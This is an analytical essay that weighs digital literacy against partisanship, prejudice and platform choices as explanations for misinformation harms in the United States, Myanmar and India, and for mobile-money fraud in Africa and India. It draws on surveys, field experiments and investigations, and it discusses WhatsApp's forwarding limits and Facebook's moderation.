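Most surveys of belief in false news show everyone the false items, so they can't separate people misled by a false story from people who would have answered wrongly anyway. Anspach and Carlson (2022), in *Not who you think?*, dealt with this by randomly assigning 1,079 Americans to one of two imitation Facebook feeds in September 2020. Both feeds had six posts, including true reports that Russia was trying to interfere in the coming election. In one feed, two of the posts carried a story, invented by the researchers, that European Union bankers were bribing state officials to change vote counts. Participants then answered two questions, about who posed the greatest threat to the election and how foreign adversaries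 were trying to disrupt it.

Among people who saw only true posts, the young and those with low information literacy (skill in finding and evaluating information) gave more wrong answers. These differences disappeared among people who saw the false posts. The false posts had little effect on those two groups and did the most harm to older people and those with high information literacy, because they had been right more often to begin with.

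This result is some evidence against the literacy explanation, since skill seems to have been associated with knowing the facts but not with resisting a false story. Digital literacy, which Anspach and Carlson measured separately, had no link with wrong answers. The result doesn't show that less literate people already believed the false story, which the researchers had only just invented. Many people in the true-posts group were probably guessing, and someone who would have guessed wrong anyway has less room to do worse, even if the false story convinces them. The experiment also used a single story and two questions, and only 28% of the people who got the false posts clicked on one.

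### Why surveys and browsing data disagree

Surveys and browsing records give different results partly because they cover different material. Survey researchers usually choose headlines that fact-checkers have rated false. Researchers with browsing data usually count every visit to a site on a list of unreliable sources, and most such sites mix fabricated stories with hyperpartisan ones. An older person who reads only slanted but factual articles on these sites could do well in the survey and still look gullible in the browsing data.

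Survey researchers also tend to show equal numbers of false headlines favouring each party, whereas most dubious political content online in the United States leans right. Suppose a Republican rejects every false story that favours Democrats and believes half of those that favour Republicans. This person would believe a quarter of the false headlines in a balanced survey, but 45% of the false stories online if nine in ten of them favoured Republicans. *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Lyons said that much of older adults' apparent discernment comes from Republicans rejecting stories that favour Democrats. This weakens the claim that older people are good at spotting false stories, which was half of the puzzle.

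People also see the same story repeatedly online. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (Lyons, 2023) found that having seen a false headline about two weeks earlier raised its accuracy rating from 1.83 to 1.98 among people over 60, and from 2.04 to 2.09 among people under 30. The effect is small, and the older group still believed the repeated headline less than the younger group did, but the headline was repeated only once, and more repetition might have a larger effect.

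Finally, surveys describe the average older person, while in studies that count visits or shares, a few heavy users can account for most of the total. Both kinds of study can be right if most older people are careful and a small minority is not.

Health content offers a partial test of the two explanations because it appeals less to partisanship. Lyons and others tracked the browsing of 1,059 Americans for four weeks. Only 13% visited a low-credibility health site, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, and a tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of the visits. University of Utah Health's *Cancer misinformation and aging populations* (2025) reports that over 20% of people over 60 visited such a site, compared with 5% of people under 30. Lyons says the age effect is much bigger for politics, as the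 partisanship explanation predicts. But the age gap for health sites is still fourfold, and Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* reports that older participants had the most trouble judging claims about the causes of cancer. Lack of skill or knowledge may matter more in health than in politics.

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure digital literacy, strength of partisanship and online behaviour in the same people. Supporters of the literacy explanation need to show that, among equally partisan older people, the less skilled visit and share more dubious news. A digital literacy course that changed what older people share, and not only how they rate headlines, would be stronger evidence. Supporters of the partisanship explanation need to show that older people with weak party ties behave much like the young. They also need to explain why older people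 visit the dubious health sites, which most of them reached directly or from other low-credibility sites rather than through partisan news.

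## Facebook's arrival in Myanmar

Myanmar is a mostly Buddhist country with a long history of military rule. Most people who joined Facebook there in the 2010s had only recently come online, usually on a phone and without having used a computer before. While they were joining, the army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State in the west. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018), reports that some 700,000 Rohingya fled the country. Activists had been warning Facebook about hatred on the platform since 2012, and they recall the company answering that people lacked digital literacy.

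### From almost no internet to 20 million users

In 2009 less than 1% of Myanmar's population had a smartphone or home internet, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook paid the non-profit consultancy BSR to write. A SIM card cost about $2,000 that year, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A partly civilian government took over in 2011, ended press censorship in 2012 and opened the phone market in 2013. Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar began selling service in 2014, and the price of a SIM card fell to about $1.50. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and most of the phones people bought were smartphones, according to Reuters.

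Myanmar's first privately owned daily newspapers in half a century appeared in April 2013, so independent news was almost as new there as the internet. Adults had therefore had little chance to gain the knowledge of news that helps older Americans.

Most phones on sale in Myanmar came with Facebook already installed, and Facebook had 7.3 million active users there in 2015. In mid-2016 the state phone company, MPT, launched Free Basics, a Facebook programme that let customers use Facebook and a few other services without paying for data. It also launched Facebook Flex, which showed text for free but charged for pictures and video. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* reports that the number of users then more than doubled. Free Basics does not account for all of this growth, because cheap phones were spreading at the same time. The Outline's *After harsh criticism, Facebook quietly pulls services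 from developing countries* reports that, according to users, the free service had stopped without notice by August 2017. The number of Facebook users still grew by 29% in the year to January 2018.

By then Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar, roughly as many as used the internet at all. The Outline reports 30 million for 2017, which is hard to believe when only 34% of the country's 53 million people were online. Even 20 million may overstate the number of people, since BSR heard that many users had two to six accounts.

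### What low literacy meant in practice

BSR describes a large population of users who did not know how to use a browser, set up an email address or judge what they read online. Someone who cannot use a browser cannot check a claim from Facebook elsewhere online. Many people did not know they could look elsewhere, because they thought Facebook was the whole internet.

Phone shops often opened Facebook accounts for customers, who didn't know their own username or password. Some shop owners kept these details and used them to extort money. This is the clearest case in Myanmar of weak digital skills directly harming users, since anyone who could open an account or change a password could have avoided it. BSR does not estimate how many people this happened to. Its interviewees also described young adults sharing passwords and shoppers posting bank details in public comments.

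BSR judged that rural people, poorer people and people with less education were more vulnerable to hate speech and misinformation. It described older users as particularly unskilled and more conservative, and thought they might be more likely to follow extreme nationalists. BSR based these judgments on consultations during two visits rather than a survey of users. It consulted about 60 people and organisations, including activists, charities, officials and foreign companies. Several of them urged Facebook to meet people in villages, which suggests that few villagers had been consulted.

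BSR does not say whether "vulnerable" means more exposed to hate speech or more easily convinced by it. Two-thirds of the population were still offline in January 2018, probably including most of the rural poor, who may have seen less hate speech than city dwellers but believed more of what they saw. Chinese surveys found that pattern for fraud, but nobody measured it in Myanmar.

### The people deceived and the people harmed

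The shopkeeper's customer was extorted because they lacked a skill, but the Rohingya suffered because other people believed rumours on Facebook that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques and preparing a holy war. A Rohingya family's own digital literacy could not protect it from neighbours who believed these rumours. The formula for expected harm does not cover this case, because the people deceived were not the people who suffered. Believing the rumours usually did the believers no harm, so they had less reason to become careful than someone who has lost money to a fraudster. Rumours on WhatsApp led to mob killings in India in a similar way.

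In some cases, the people who were deceived probably committed the violence themselves. In 2014 the nationalist monk Wirathu shared a false report of a rape, and riots followed in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. Two people died, and the government blocked Facebook. Activists describe these events in the Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022).

Facebook users' credulity was at most a contributing cause of the violence of 2017. On 25 August a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers acting on orders did not need to believe what they read on Facebook, and the army was itself a major source of the propaganda there. False beliefs among ordinary users could have made the operations easier by winning public support for them. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, most people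 accepted the government's description of the Rohingya as terrorists, and the army's audience on Facebook grew quickly in those months.

### Did Facebook increase the violence?

In *When Facebook is the internet* (2021), the economist Tuuli Tähtinen tried to measure Facebook's effect on conflict in Myanmar. People there reached the internet mainly through Facebook, which makes it easier to separate Facebook's effects from those of the internet. Tähtinen used a sudden change in Facebook's availability together with local differences in mobile coverage, since people can use Facebook on a phone only where there is a signal. If conflict changes differently in places with and without coverage once Facebook becomes more available, Facebook is a likely reason, provided that nothing else changed differently in those places at the same time.

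Tähtinen found that access to social media made conflict less frequent on average. But the effect varied between regions, and the pattern suggested that inflammatory posts may have escalated conflict where ethnic tension was already high, as it was in Rakhine State. This second result is more tentative, but it concerns the places where the worst violence happened.

The average result is good evidence against the idea that giving inexperienced people Facebook leads to violence wherever they are. It is weaker evidence about the attacks on the Rohingya, because a comparison between places can only detect effects that differ between them. If posts read in Yangon, the largest city, increased national support for an army operation in Rakhine, areas with and without a signal might look the same. Counting how often conflict occurs also gives little weight to its severity. Tähtinen studied access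 to Facebook, not skill in using it, so the results cannot show whether more digitally literate users would have behaved differently.

Communal violence broke out in Rakhine in 2012, when only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, according to Reuters. The Lowy Institute says that rumours at the time spread mostly by word of mouth, while the activists say that Facebook rumours set off several of the clashes of 2012 and 2013. Both could be true if a few people read a rumour online and told everybody else, but then most of the people who heard it could not have used digital skills to judge it.

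### User skill and the company's choices

The activists reject the literacy explanation. They say they told Facebook repeatedly that the problem was organised groups with a political agenda, while the company focused on translating its rules and teaching users how to behave. The activists are not neutral, because they have campaigned on the subject for years, but Facebook had an interest in the literacy explanation, which would have cost much less to act on.

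In IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), United Nations investigators concluded that 43 pages Facebook had removed in 2018 formed one network with clear ties to Myanmar's army. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and posted the same material within minutes of each other. Between July and December 2017 they carried 10,485 items of hate speech, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. Some were disguised as pages about celebrities and popular culture.

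A skilled reader would have struggled to see through this, since the investigators relied on records of administrators and internet addresses that ordinary users could not see. Checking another source, the standard advice, might have made things worse. When the government claimed that the Rohingya were burning their own houses, a leading news outlet reported it as fact, and the supporting photographs later proved to be staged. The official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the head of the civilian government and a Nobel peace laureate, dismissed reports of rape by soldiers as fake. BSR lists teachers, politicians and celebrities among the people who posted about race and religion, so prejudice was not confined to people with little education.

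Much of the hateful content also contained no factual claim to check. Cartoons showed the Rohingya as animals, and the people running one popular page asked readers to "like" a post if they wanted the army to kill all the Rohingya. Better digital skills would help people recognize false reports about Muslims, but would not remove hatred they already felt.

Facebook had very few Burmese-speaking reviewers. In May 2014 it told the activists that it had one. In 2015 it had about four, according to Reuters, or one for every 1.8 million users. Other reviewers saw Burmese posts but could not understand them. The company translated its tool for reporting abuse into Burmese in 2014, and the activists encouraged people to use it, but most reports never reached a reviewer. The system often closed them with a notice that the post did not break the rules, so users who had learned to report hate speech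 were wrongly told that it was allowed.

Fonts made both problems worse. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with Zawgyi, a font system incompatible with Unicode, the international standard. These phones could not properly display instructions written in Unicode, so some people who seemed unable to follow Facebook's guidance may have been unable to read it. The incompatibility also made it harder for Facebook's software to recognise slurs. Facebook did not create it, but could have hired more people to review posts the software could not interpret.

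In April 2016 Facebook also began sharing advertising revenue with publishers in Myanmar through a programme called Instant Articles. The activists say that hundreds of sensational websites appeared within months, and that many used fear of Muslims to attract readers.

BSR concluded that Facebook had not caused or contributed to the threats to people's safety, but was "directly linked" to them through its users' actions. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that BSR hardly examined Facebook's past conduct. That objection is fair, but the critique is wrong to say that BSR ignored the "directly linked" category. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted more blame on Facebook's behalf, agreeing that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people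 from using the platform to incite violence.

The two explanations are compatible, since organised propaganda works better on people who cannot check it. But Facebook's failings are much better documented than the role of digital literacy. That role is a guess, because nobody has compared more and less skilled users in Myanmar to see who believed the propaganda.

### Which later measures worked

In 2014 activists and Facebook released a set of stickers that users could post under hateful messages to object to them. Facebook's ranking system treated stickers as a strong sign of interest, so according to the activists, posting them caused the hateful messages to be shown to more people.

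Facebook also tried to improve digital literacy. In 2018 it announced a six-month pilot to update a digital skills course and teach it through a network of libraries. Warofka's announcement includes no target for what people should learn and no plan to test whether they believed fewer rumours afterwards.

Facebook published figures on its moderation in Myanmar. By November 2018 it had 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, about one for every 200,000 users. Of the hate speech it acted on in the last quarter of 2017, it had found 13% before anyone reported it. That share rose to 63% in the third quarter of 2018, when it acted on about 64,000 items. The increase shows that detection improved, but the figures do not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed, because they exclude posts that nobody found.

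In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the army, which had almost 12 million followers in total. Global Voices (2018) reported that the army's commander-in-chief opened an account on the Russian network VKontakte and had about 35,000 followers within two weeks. The army therefore lost most of its known audience, at least at first. The activists also credit Facebook's ban on Ma Ba Tha, the Buddhist nationalist movement to which Wirathu belonged, with bringing the movement under control. But they say most of the main figures in the campaign against the Rohingya were still on Facebook in 2022. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes later removals of pages that Facebook traced to members of the police.

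The most recent outside test of Facebook's moderation comes from Human Rights Myanmar, a monitoring group that followed 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. It waited a month, then reported the posts that were still online from ordinary accounts inside the country and appealed every rejection. According to the Burmese news outlet DVB's *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026), 57% disappeared in the first month. DVB credits Facebook's automated systems, but Human Rights Myanmar could not tell whether Facebook or the people who posted them had deleted them. Facebook removed three of the 100 posts the group reported, and removed or restricted a few more after appeals. About 36% of the original posts stayed online.

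More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya. The group found the posts by searching for them, so these percentages do not describe all hate speech in Myanmar. It also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count. Still, the result suggests that teaching people to report hate speech achieves little unless the company acts on the reports.

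## WhatsApp rumours and mob killings in India

In 2017 and 2018, false rumours spread in India on WhatsApp, a messaging app owned by Facebook, that strangers were abducting children, sometimes to sell their organs. Mobs then attacked strangers, so, as in Myanmar, the victims were rarely the people who had believed the rumours. WhatsApp had more than 200 million users in India, many of them new to the internet, and a common explanation was that they could not judge the messages they received. WhatsApp paid for lessons and advertisements about false messages, and it also reduced the number of people to whom all users, whatever their skill, could forward a message at once.

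### The killings

On 1 July 2018 five men got off a bus in Rainpada, a village in the western state of Maharashtra. They belonged to a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms. Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India* (2018) describes how they sat down under a tree to eat and gave a biscuit to a young girl. Warnings about kidnappers had been going around on WhatsApp for about a week, and a crowd formed to ask the men who they were. Some villagers locked the men in the village office to protect them. Over the next 40 minutes thousands of people gathered outside, and some broke in and beat all five to death. The nearest police were in a town 25 miles away and arrived too late. A court later sentenced seven men to life imprisonment, according to a court report by Modak.

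Police think one video helped spread the fear. It showed rows of dead children half covered with sheets, while a voice told parents to look out for kidnappers. The photographs were real, but the children had died in a chemical attack in Syria in 2013. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* describes another video, in which a man on a motorcycle seems to snatch a child from the street. It came from a child-safety film made in Pakistan. Somebody had cut the ending, where the man returns the child and holds up a sign about how quickly a kidnapping can happen. Mobs killed an estimated ten people after this clip spread.

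There was no official count of the deaths. IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, counted 33 people killed in 69 incidents between January 2017 and July 2018. The BBC counted 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years, checking each against at least two further news sources. The BBC's incident count is probably lower because it included only fatal attacks. It searched only English-language news, so it may have missed some. Twenty of the 23 attacks it counted took place between April and July 2018.

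### Who passed the rumours on

The phone company Jio launched in India in 2016 and gave away unlimited data for almost a year. Its competitors cut their prices, and mobile internet spread quickly into the countryside. The Pulitzer Center article says that first-time users were especially vulnerable to manipulation that more experienced people would detect. It doesn't compare new and experienced users, but the claim is plausible. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, might well have traced the Syrian photographs, and someone who has just bought their first phone is unlikely to know how to do one.

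Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) came to a different view in *WhatsApp Vigilantes* (Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, 2019). They studied about 275 users in four large states through 65 interviews and 16 focus groups. They also interviewed ten experts and examined more than 1,000 messages that users had shown them. They looked at mob attacks on supposed kidnappers and on people accused of possessing beef or killing cows, which many Hindus hold sacred. The victims of the attacks over cows and beef were mostly Muslims and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy.

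They concluded that people spread ideologically charged falsehoods mainly out of prejudice, not because they lacked digital skills. The typical sharer was a young or middle-aged Hindu man of upper or middle caste who was good with technology. Such men also seemed more likely to set up and run the groups where these messages circulated. Dalits, Muslims, women and rural people with weaker skills were less likely to create such messages or pass them on. One young man in Madhya Pradesh had received a video that appeared to show a man killing a cow, with a text saying that only true Hindus would share it. Asked whether he had forwarded it, he said sometimes you have to, because what "they" are doing is wrong.

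Banaji and Bhat distinguish functional media literacy, such as being able to search Google or edit a picture, from critical media literacy, which includes understanding whose interests a message serves. The people who made and mass-forwarded false messages had plenty of functional literacy. Even people who wanted to check a message could reach the wrong conclusion, because television news often repeated the same stories about Muslims. One student told the researchers that fake messages come mostly from villagers who cannot read. A few minutes later, he said he had received four videos of an attack on Indian police in Kashmir and shared them before finding out that three were fake.

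The study is weaker evidence about digital skill than it may seem. The researchers found participants through local contacts, often organisations doing grassroots democratic work, and did not claim the sample was representative. Most participants were between 18 and about 45. Nobody took a test of digital literacy, and participants chose which messages to show, so the researchers judged the link between skill and sharing from conversations. WhatsApp funded the work, though Banaji and Bhat say it had no influence on the findings, and they criticise the company.

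Unequal access to phones is a bigger problem. Many of the women interviewed in villages and small towns had no smartphone, or used one only when a husband or brother left it at home. One said that if she ever got her own phone, she would first learn how to use WhatsApp. People like her forward few falsehoods because they receive few and cannot easily send them, so their low rate of forwarding doesn't show whether they would believe the falsehoods they saw. They might forward more if they get phones of their own.

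The finding about prejudice also does not apply to killings like those in Rainpada. Banaji and colleagues found no clear pattern in the caste or religion of the attackers or victims in the kidnapping cases. People passed these rumours on because they distrusted strangers and trusted whoever had sent the message. Some felt a civic duty to warn others, and some wanted to be the first in their community with local news. The researchers also mention naive older users who believed anything a respected acquaintance forwarded. Lack of skill is therefore still a reasonable partial explanation for the kidnapping rumours, although nobody has measured how much it contributed.

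It cannot be the whole explanation, because many people in the mobs may never have seen a message. Rumours that began on WhatsApp also spread by word of mouth, and a crowd of thousands that gathers in 40 minutes will include people who have only just heard the accusation from a neighbour. Some rumours may also have been deliberate lies. Vardhan (2020), in *What lynchings sparked by rumours of child lifting tell us*, describes a killing in the state of Madhya Pradesh where the labourers accused of spreading the rumour owed money to the victims, but adds that such a motive was unusual.

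Trust in the sender can also help corrections spread. *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020) reports survey experiments in India, Pakistan and Nigeria in which people were more willing to pass on a correction if it came from a relative or close friend than from an acquaintance. But interviewees found correcting others stressful, and few did it. The Indian participants were also mostly urban and well educated.

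### How WhatsApp restricted forwarding

Before July 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to up to 256 people at once, and nothing showed recipients that it had been forwarded, according to MIT Technology Review. A rumour from an unknown source therefore looked like something a friend had written. WhatsApp changed this in several steps.

WhatsApp began to label forwarded messages early in July 2018. On 19 July, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test limit on how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was five in India and, according to Fortune (2018), 20 elsewhere. WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos in India. In January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit worldwide.

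Later that year WhatsApp added a second label, a double arrow, for messages that had been through a chain of five or more forwards. In April 2020 WhatsApp (2020) announced that users could send these highly forwarded messages to only one chat at a time. In 2022 it limited users to sending any message with a forwarded label to one group at a time, down from five.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, but it can still label forwarded messages and limit forwarding. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter, which goes up by one whenever somebody forwards it. The app applies the labels and limits according to this count. The counter does not record who wrote the message, so it did not satisfy the Indian government, which wanted WhatsApp to trace the people who started rumours.

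The limits apply to the number of chats, and a group counts as one chat. Groups could have up to 256 members at the time, so a user could still reach nearly 1,300 people by forwarding a message to five full groups. Under the later one-chat limit, a single forward could reach at most about 255 people.

### Whether the limits slowed rumours

The first of the two figures WhatsApp has published is a 25% fall in forwarded messages worldwide after the earlier limits. That figure counts every forward, including jokes and prayers, so it does not show how much less misinformation people received. Banaji and colleagues knew of no separate figures for India, where the five-chat limit began.

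The second figure is a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports that WhatsApp measured it about two weeks after the one-chat limit began. *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?* (Vaid, 2025) reports that WhatsApp was still citing a fall of "over 70%" five years later. The limit almost automatically produces a large fall, even if users become no more careful. If everyone who used to forward such a message to five chats now sends it to one, the number of messages drops by 80%. The figure also does not measure how many people a rumour eventually reaches.

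Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, used a simulation to estimate how forwarding limits affect the spread of misinformation. They joined public political groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia and mapped which groups had members in common. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. They modelled the spread of a false message like that of an infection. One random user posts the message, everyone in the receiving groups sees it, and each of them has a fixed chance of forwarding it to as many groups as the limit allows. The researchers ran the simulation with limits of five, 20 and 256 groups.

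Lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256. But a message that people were very keen to share eventually reached the whole network under any limit. When the researchers used the actual intervals between posts in the Indian groups, such a message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with a five-chat limit. A delay can still help by giving police and fact-checkers time to respond, and four-fifths of the images in the data stopped circulating within two days anyway. The simulation covered only public groups, where many members are strangers. Most WhatsApp conversations are in private chats, and the average group has fewer than ten members, so a rumour may well spread more slowly outside public groups. The researchers did not test the one-chat limit, which came later.

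Two studies of real messages show that much content still gets past WhatsApp's forwarding limits. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", 59% did not carry the mark. The paper concludes that users can easily get around the limits. One likely way is to save a picture and post it as new, which would reset the forwarding count.

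*Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) draws on 53,389 messages from 164 groups in a village in the state of Jharkhand, collected in the summer of 2023, when all the limits were in force. Only 604 messages, about 1%, had the "forwarded many times" label, but more than a quarter of those contained misinformation. Fact-checkers had already debunked much of it, yet none of the 604 messages contained a fact-check. The data came from 31 men, none of them Muslim, whom one of the researchers recruited in his home village. There are no comparable data from before 2018, so the study cannot show whether the limits reduced misinformation.

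None of these studies measured violence. Killings continued after the five-chat limit. In August 2019, mobs in the state of Bihar killed five people in eight attacks over kidnapping rumours, according to Scroll.in, although police said no child was missing in those areas. The same report gives a national total of 44 deaths since 2012. If that total is comparable with IndiaSpend's 33 deaths up to July 2018, at most 11 people died in the following year or so, which would be a clear fall. But news databases differ in what they include, and the LSE researchers give a total of nearly 50. Arrests, news coverage and the natural fading of a rumour could also explain a fall, so a fall would not show that the limits worked.

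### What a limit does whatever the user's skill

A forwarding limit reduces exposure, the first term in the formula for expected harm, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment. A person who would believe the video of the dead children is less likely to harm someone if they never receive it. The forwarded label, by contrast, works only if people notice it and know what it implies. Garimella and colleagues cite interviews in which users understood the labels in various ways, not always as a reason for doubt.

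Skilled users can escape the forwarding limits more easily than unskilled ones. Banaji and colleagues found that younger people often used unofficial versions of WhatsApp that still allowed mass forwarding, and learned from YouTube how to install them. When WhatsApp banned accounts for bulk messaging, their owners could buy a new SIM card and continue. The limits therefore restrict ordinary users who forward a warning in good faith more than they restrict organised propagandists, and may do more against kidnapping rumours than against campaigns that vilify Muslims.

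Forwarding limits also do little to stop a rumour that only has to spread locally. A journalist in Mumbai told the LSE researchers about a village where people found animal remains near the house of a Muslim family that had just held a wedding feast. Somebody photographed the remains and wrote on WhatsApp that the family had slaughtered a cow. Within minutes thousands of people had gathered at the house, and they assaulted the father. Such a message only has to reach a few local groups, which the five-chat limit allows, and the people who came were ready to believe it.

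## Fraud on mobile money and instant payments in Africa and India

The cheap phones that brought people in Africa and India online also gave many of them their first way to pay electronically. Phone payments are quick and hard to reverse, so one misunderstanding can cost a family a good part of its monthly income. Several common frauds depend on the victim not knowing how the payment system works, so if low digital literacy makes people easier to deceive, the effect should be easy to see in phone payments.

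### How the payments work

Mobile money lets people store and send money without a bank account. Customers open a mobile money account, usually called a wallet, with an identity document and a phone number, which serves as the account number. To send money, they open a text menu that works on almost any phone, enter the recipient's number and the amount, and confirm with a PIN. To deposit or withdraw cash, they visit an agent, often a shopkeeper who also sells groceries or phone credit. For a deposit, the agent takes the cash, adds the same amount to the wallet and earns a commission from the provider.

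India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) usually moves money between ordinary bank accounts. The customer links an account to a phone app, then pays by typing the recipient's phone number or scanning a QR code. The money arrives within seconds, whichever bank the recipient uses. UPI also lets businesses send payment requests, which customers approve by entering a PIN. Individuals could once send these requests too.

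### What the victims misunderstand

In the "sent by mistake" fraud, the victim gets a text that looks like a provider's notice of incoming money. The fraudster claims to have sent the money to the wrong number and asks for it back. No money has arrived, so a victim who agrees sends their own. Checking the wallet's balance would expose the trick, but the story is believable because real mistakes are common. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) found in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* that 80% of people using payment services had at some point sent money to a wrong number.

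In UPI request fraud, a fraudster poses as a buyer for something the seller has advertised, such as a used sofa, and offers to pay at once. The fraudster sends a payment request and tells the seller to enter a PIN to receive the money. Entering the PIN actually approves a payment to the fraudster. The seller doesn't know that UPI never requires a PIN to receive money.

An agent who overcharges relies on the customer not knowing the official fee. A "digital arrest" scam exploits fear as well as ignorance of the law. The caller, usually on video, poses as a police officer, accuses the victim of a crime, and orders them to stay on the call, tell nobody and transfer their savings for "checking". Indian police have no power to arrest anyone by video call, but a frightened person may not stop to check.

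### Who loses money in Africa

Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, has surveyed users of these services in several African countries. Its interviewers approached people at markets in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,001 users, half in the two largest cities and half in two rural districts. The Kenyan survey had the same design and covered 1,000 users. *Consumer Protection in Digital Financial Services* (Mwesigwa, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 3,780 Nigerians in 24 states in early 2024. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Tanzania 2025* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2025) reports the Tanzanian survey.

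The table shows their results for the year before each interview. The fourth column is the share who lost money divided by the share who faced a fraud attempt, which gives a rough measure of susceptibility.

| Country | Met a fraud attempt | Lost money to fraud | Losses as a share of those who met an attempt | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 70% | 14% | 20% | $19 |
| Uganda | 61% | 9% | 15% | $22 |
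| Tanzania | 86% | 6% | 7% | $24 |
| Nigeria | 23% | 1% | 4% | mostly $25 or less |

These figures are too rough to rank the countries. The Nigerian survey counted only calls and texts, and its loss figure rises from 1% to 6% if it includes transactions that went wrong. Almost half of its respondents had a degree or diploma, compared with 6% of Nigerian users in a nationally representative survey. The Kenyan and Ugandan samples include too many city dwellers to represent all users.

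The median loss in Uganda, $22, equals 23% of a typical household's monthly income in the areas surveyed. Victims there were more likely to be urban and educated, so they may have earned more than the typical household and lost a smaller share of their income. The loss would still be serious, because half of the Ugandans said they would struggle to find $52 within a month in an emergency, and 81% of the Kenyans would struggle to find $100.

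Educated Ugandans reported more fraud attempts and more losses. The less educated were less likely to protect their phones with a PIN or password, but they were not the most frequent victims. In Kenya, education made no clear difference to how many attempts people reported. Rural and older Kenyans reported more attempts, but urban and middle-aged Kenyans were more likely to have lost money.

Educated Ugandans may report more fraud attempts partly because they recognise more of them, but that explains their additional losses less well, since most people notice when money disappears. A more likely explanation is that educated city dwellers use more services and move more money, which gives fraudsters more opportunities.

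A direct test of skill better supports the literacy explanation. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 Kenyans from an online panel eight scam texts and four genuine ones, all based on real messages. Women and people with less experience of digital payments were worse at telling the two apart. But the researchers also cite a Kenyan survey in which advanced users had lost more than twice as much to fraud as basic users. Experience seems to make people harder to fool but also to give fraudsters more chances to reach them and more money to take.

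In Uganda, only 27% of people who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service sought help. Of those who sought help over lost money, 20% recovered any of it, and educated, older and financially literate people were more likely to succeed. In Kenya, 41% recovered something, and rural people did better than urban people. Literacy may therefore explain recovery in Uganda better than it explains victimization.

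### Overcharging by agents in Ghana

Researchers can measure overcharging more reliably than phone fraud because they can send people to pose as customers. The economist Francis Annan did this in villages in eastern Ghana, where providers set the fees and agents may not change them. The usual fee is 1% of the sum, with a minimum of 0.5 cedis and a maximum of 10, so a transaction of 200 cedis should cost 2 cedis.

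In *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023), trained local residents carried out 663 real transactions and recorded what mobile money agents charged. The agents overcharged on 22% of them, by an average of 3.3 cedis (about $0.65), or 82% of the official fee. Overcharging was most common when the agent handled the whole transaction at the counter and the customer had little to confirm on a phone.

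Agents receive training on the fees, while customers learn little about them when they sign up. When Annan asked for the official charge on two transactions, the median customer was right 42% of the time and the median agent 80%. In Kenya, too, customers struggle with prices. Blackmon, Mazer and Warren's *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey Report* cites a 2019 survey in which 42% of mobile-money users misread the screen that shows the price.

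Customers in Ghana were also suspicious, with 59% believing that agents had overcharged them. Annan concludes that they overestimated the problem, since agents overcharged on only 22% of transactions. But the 59% is a share of customers, and someone who visits an agent every week could easily have been overcharged at least once, so the suspicion may have been more accurate than it looks.

Annan then tested whether information would protect customers, in an experiment with 130 agents and 990 customers in 130 separate local markets. In some markets, chosen at random, customers learned the official fees for common transactions. Customers in a second group of markets received a free telephone number for reporting overcharging, and those in a third group received both the fees and the number. The researchers visited three times over two months and told the agents what the customers now knew. They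 also visited customers in the comparison markets but did not give them this information.

In a later round of test purchases, the information had cut overcharging by 21 percentage points, or 72%. Giving customers both kinds of information worked best. Other agents in the same villages, whom the researchers had not approached, also overcharged less. J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, puts the cost at about $4 per person.

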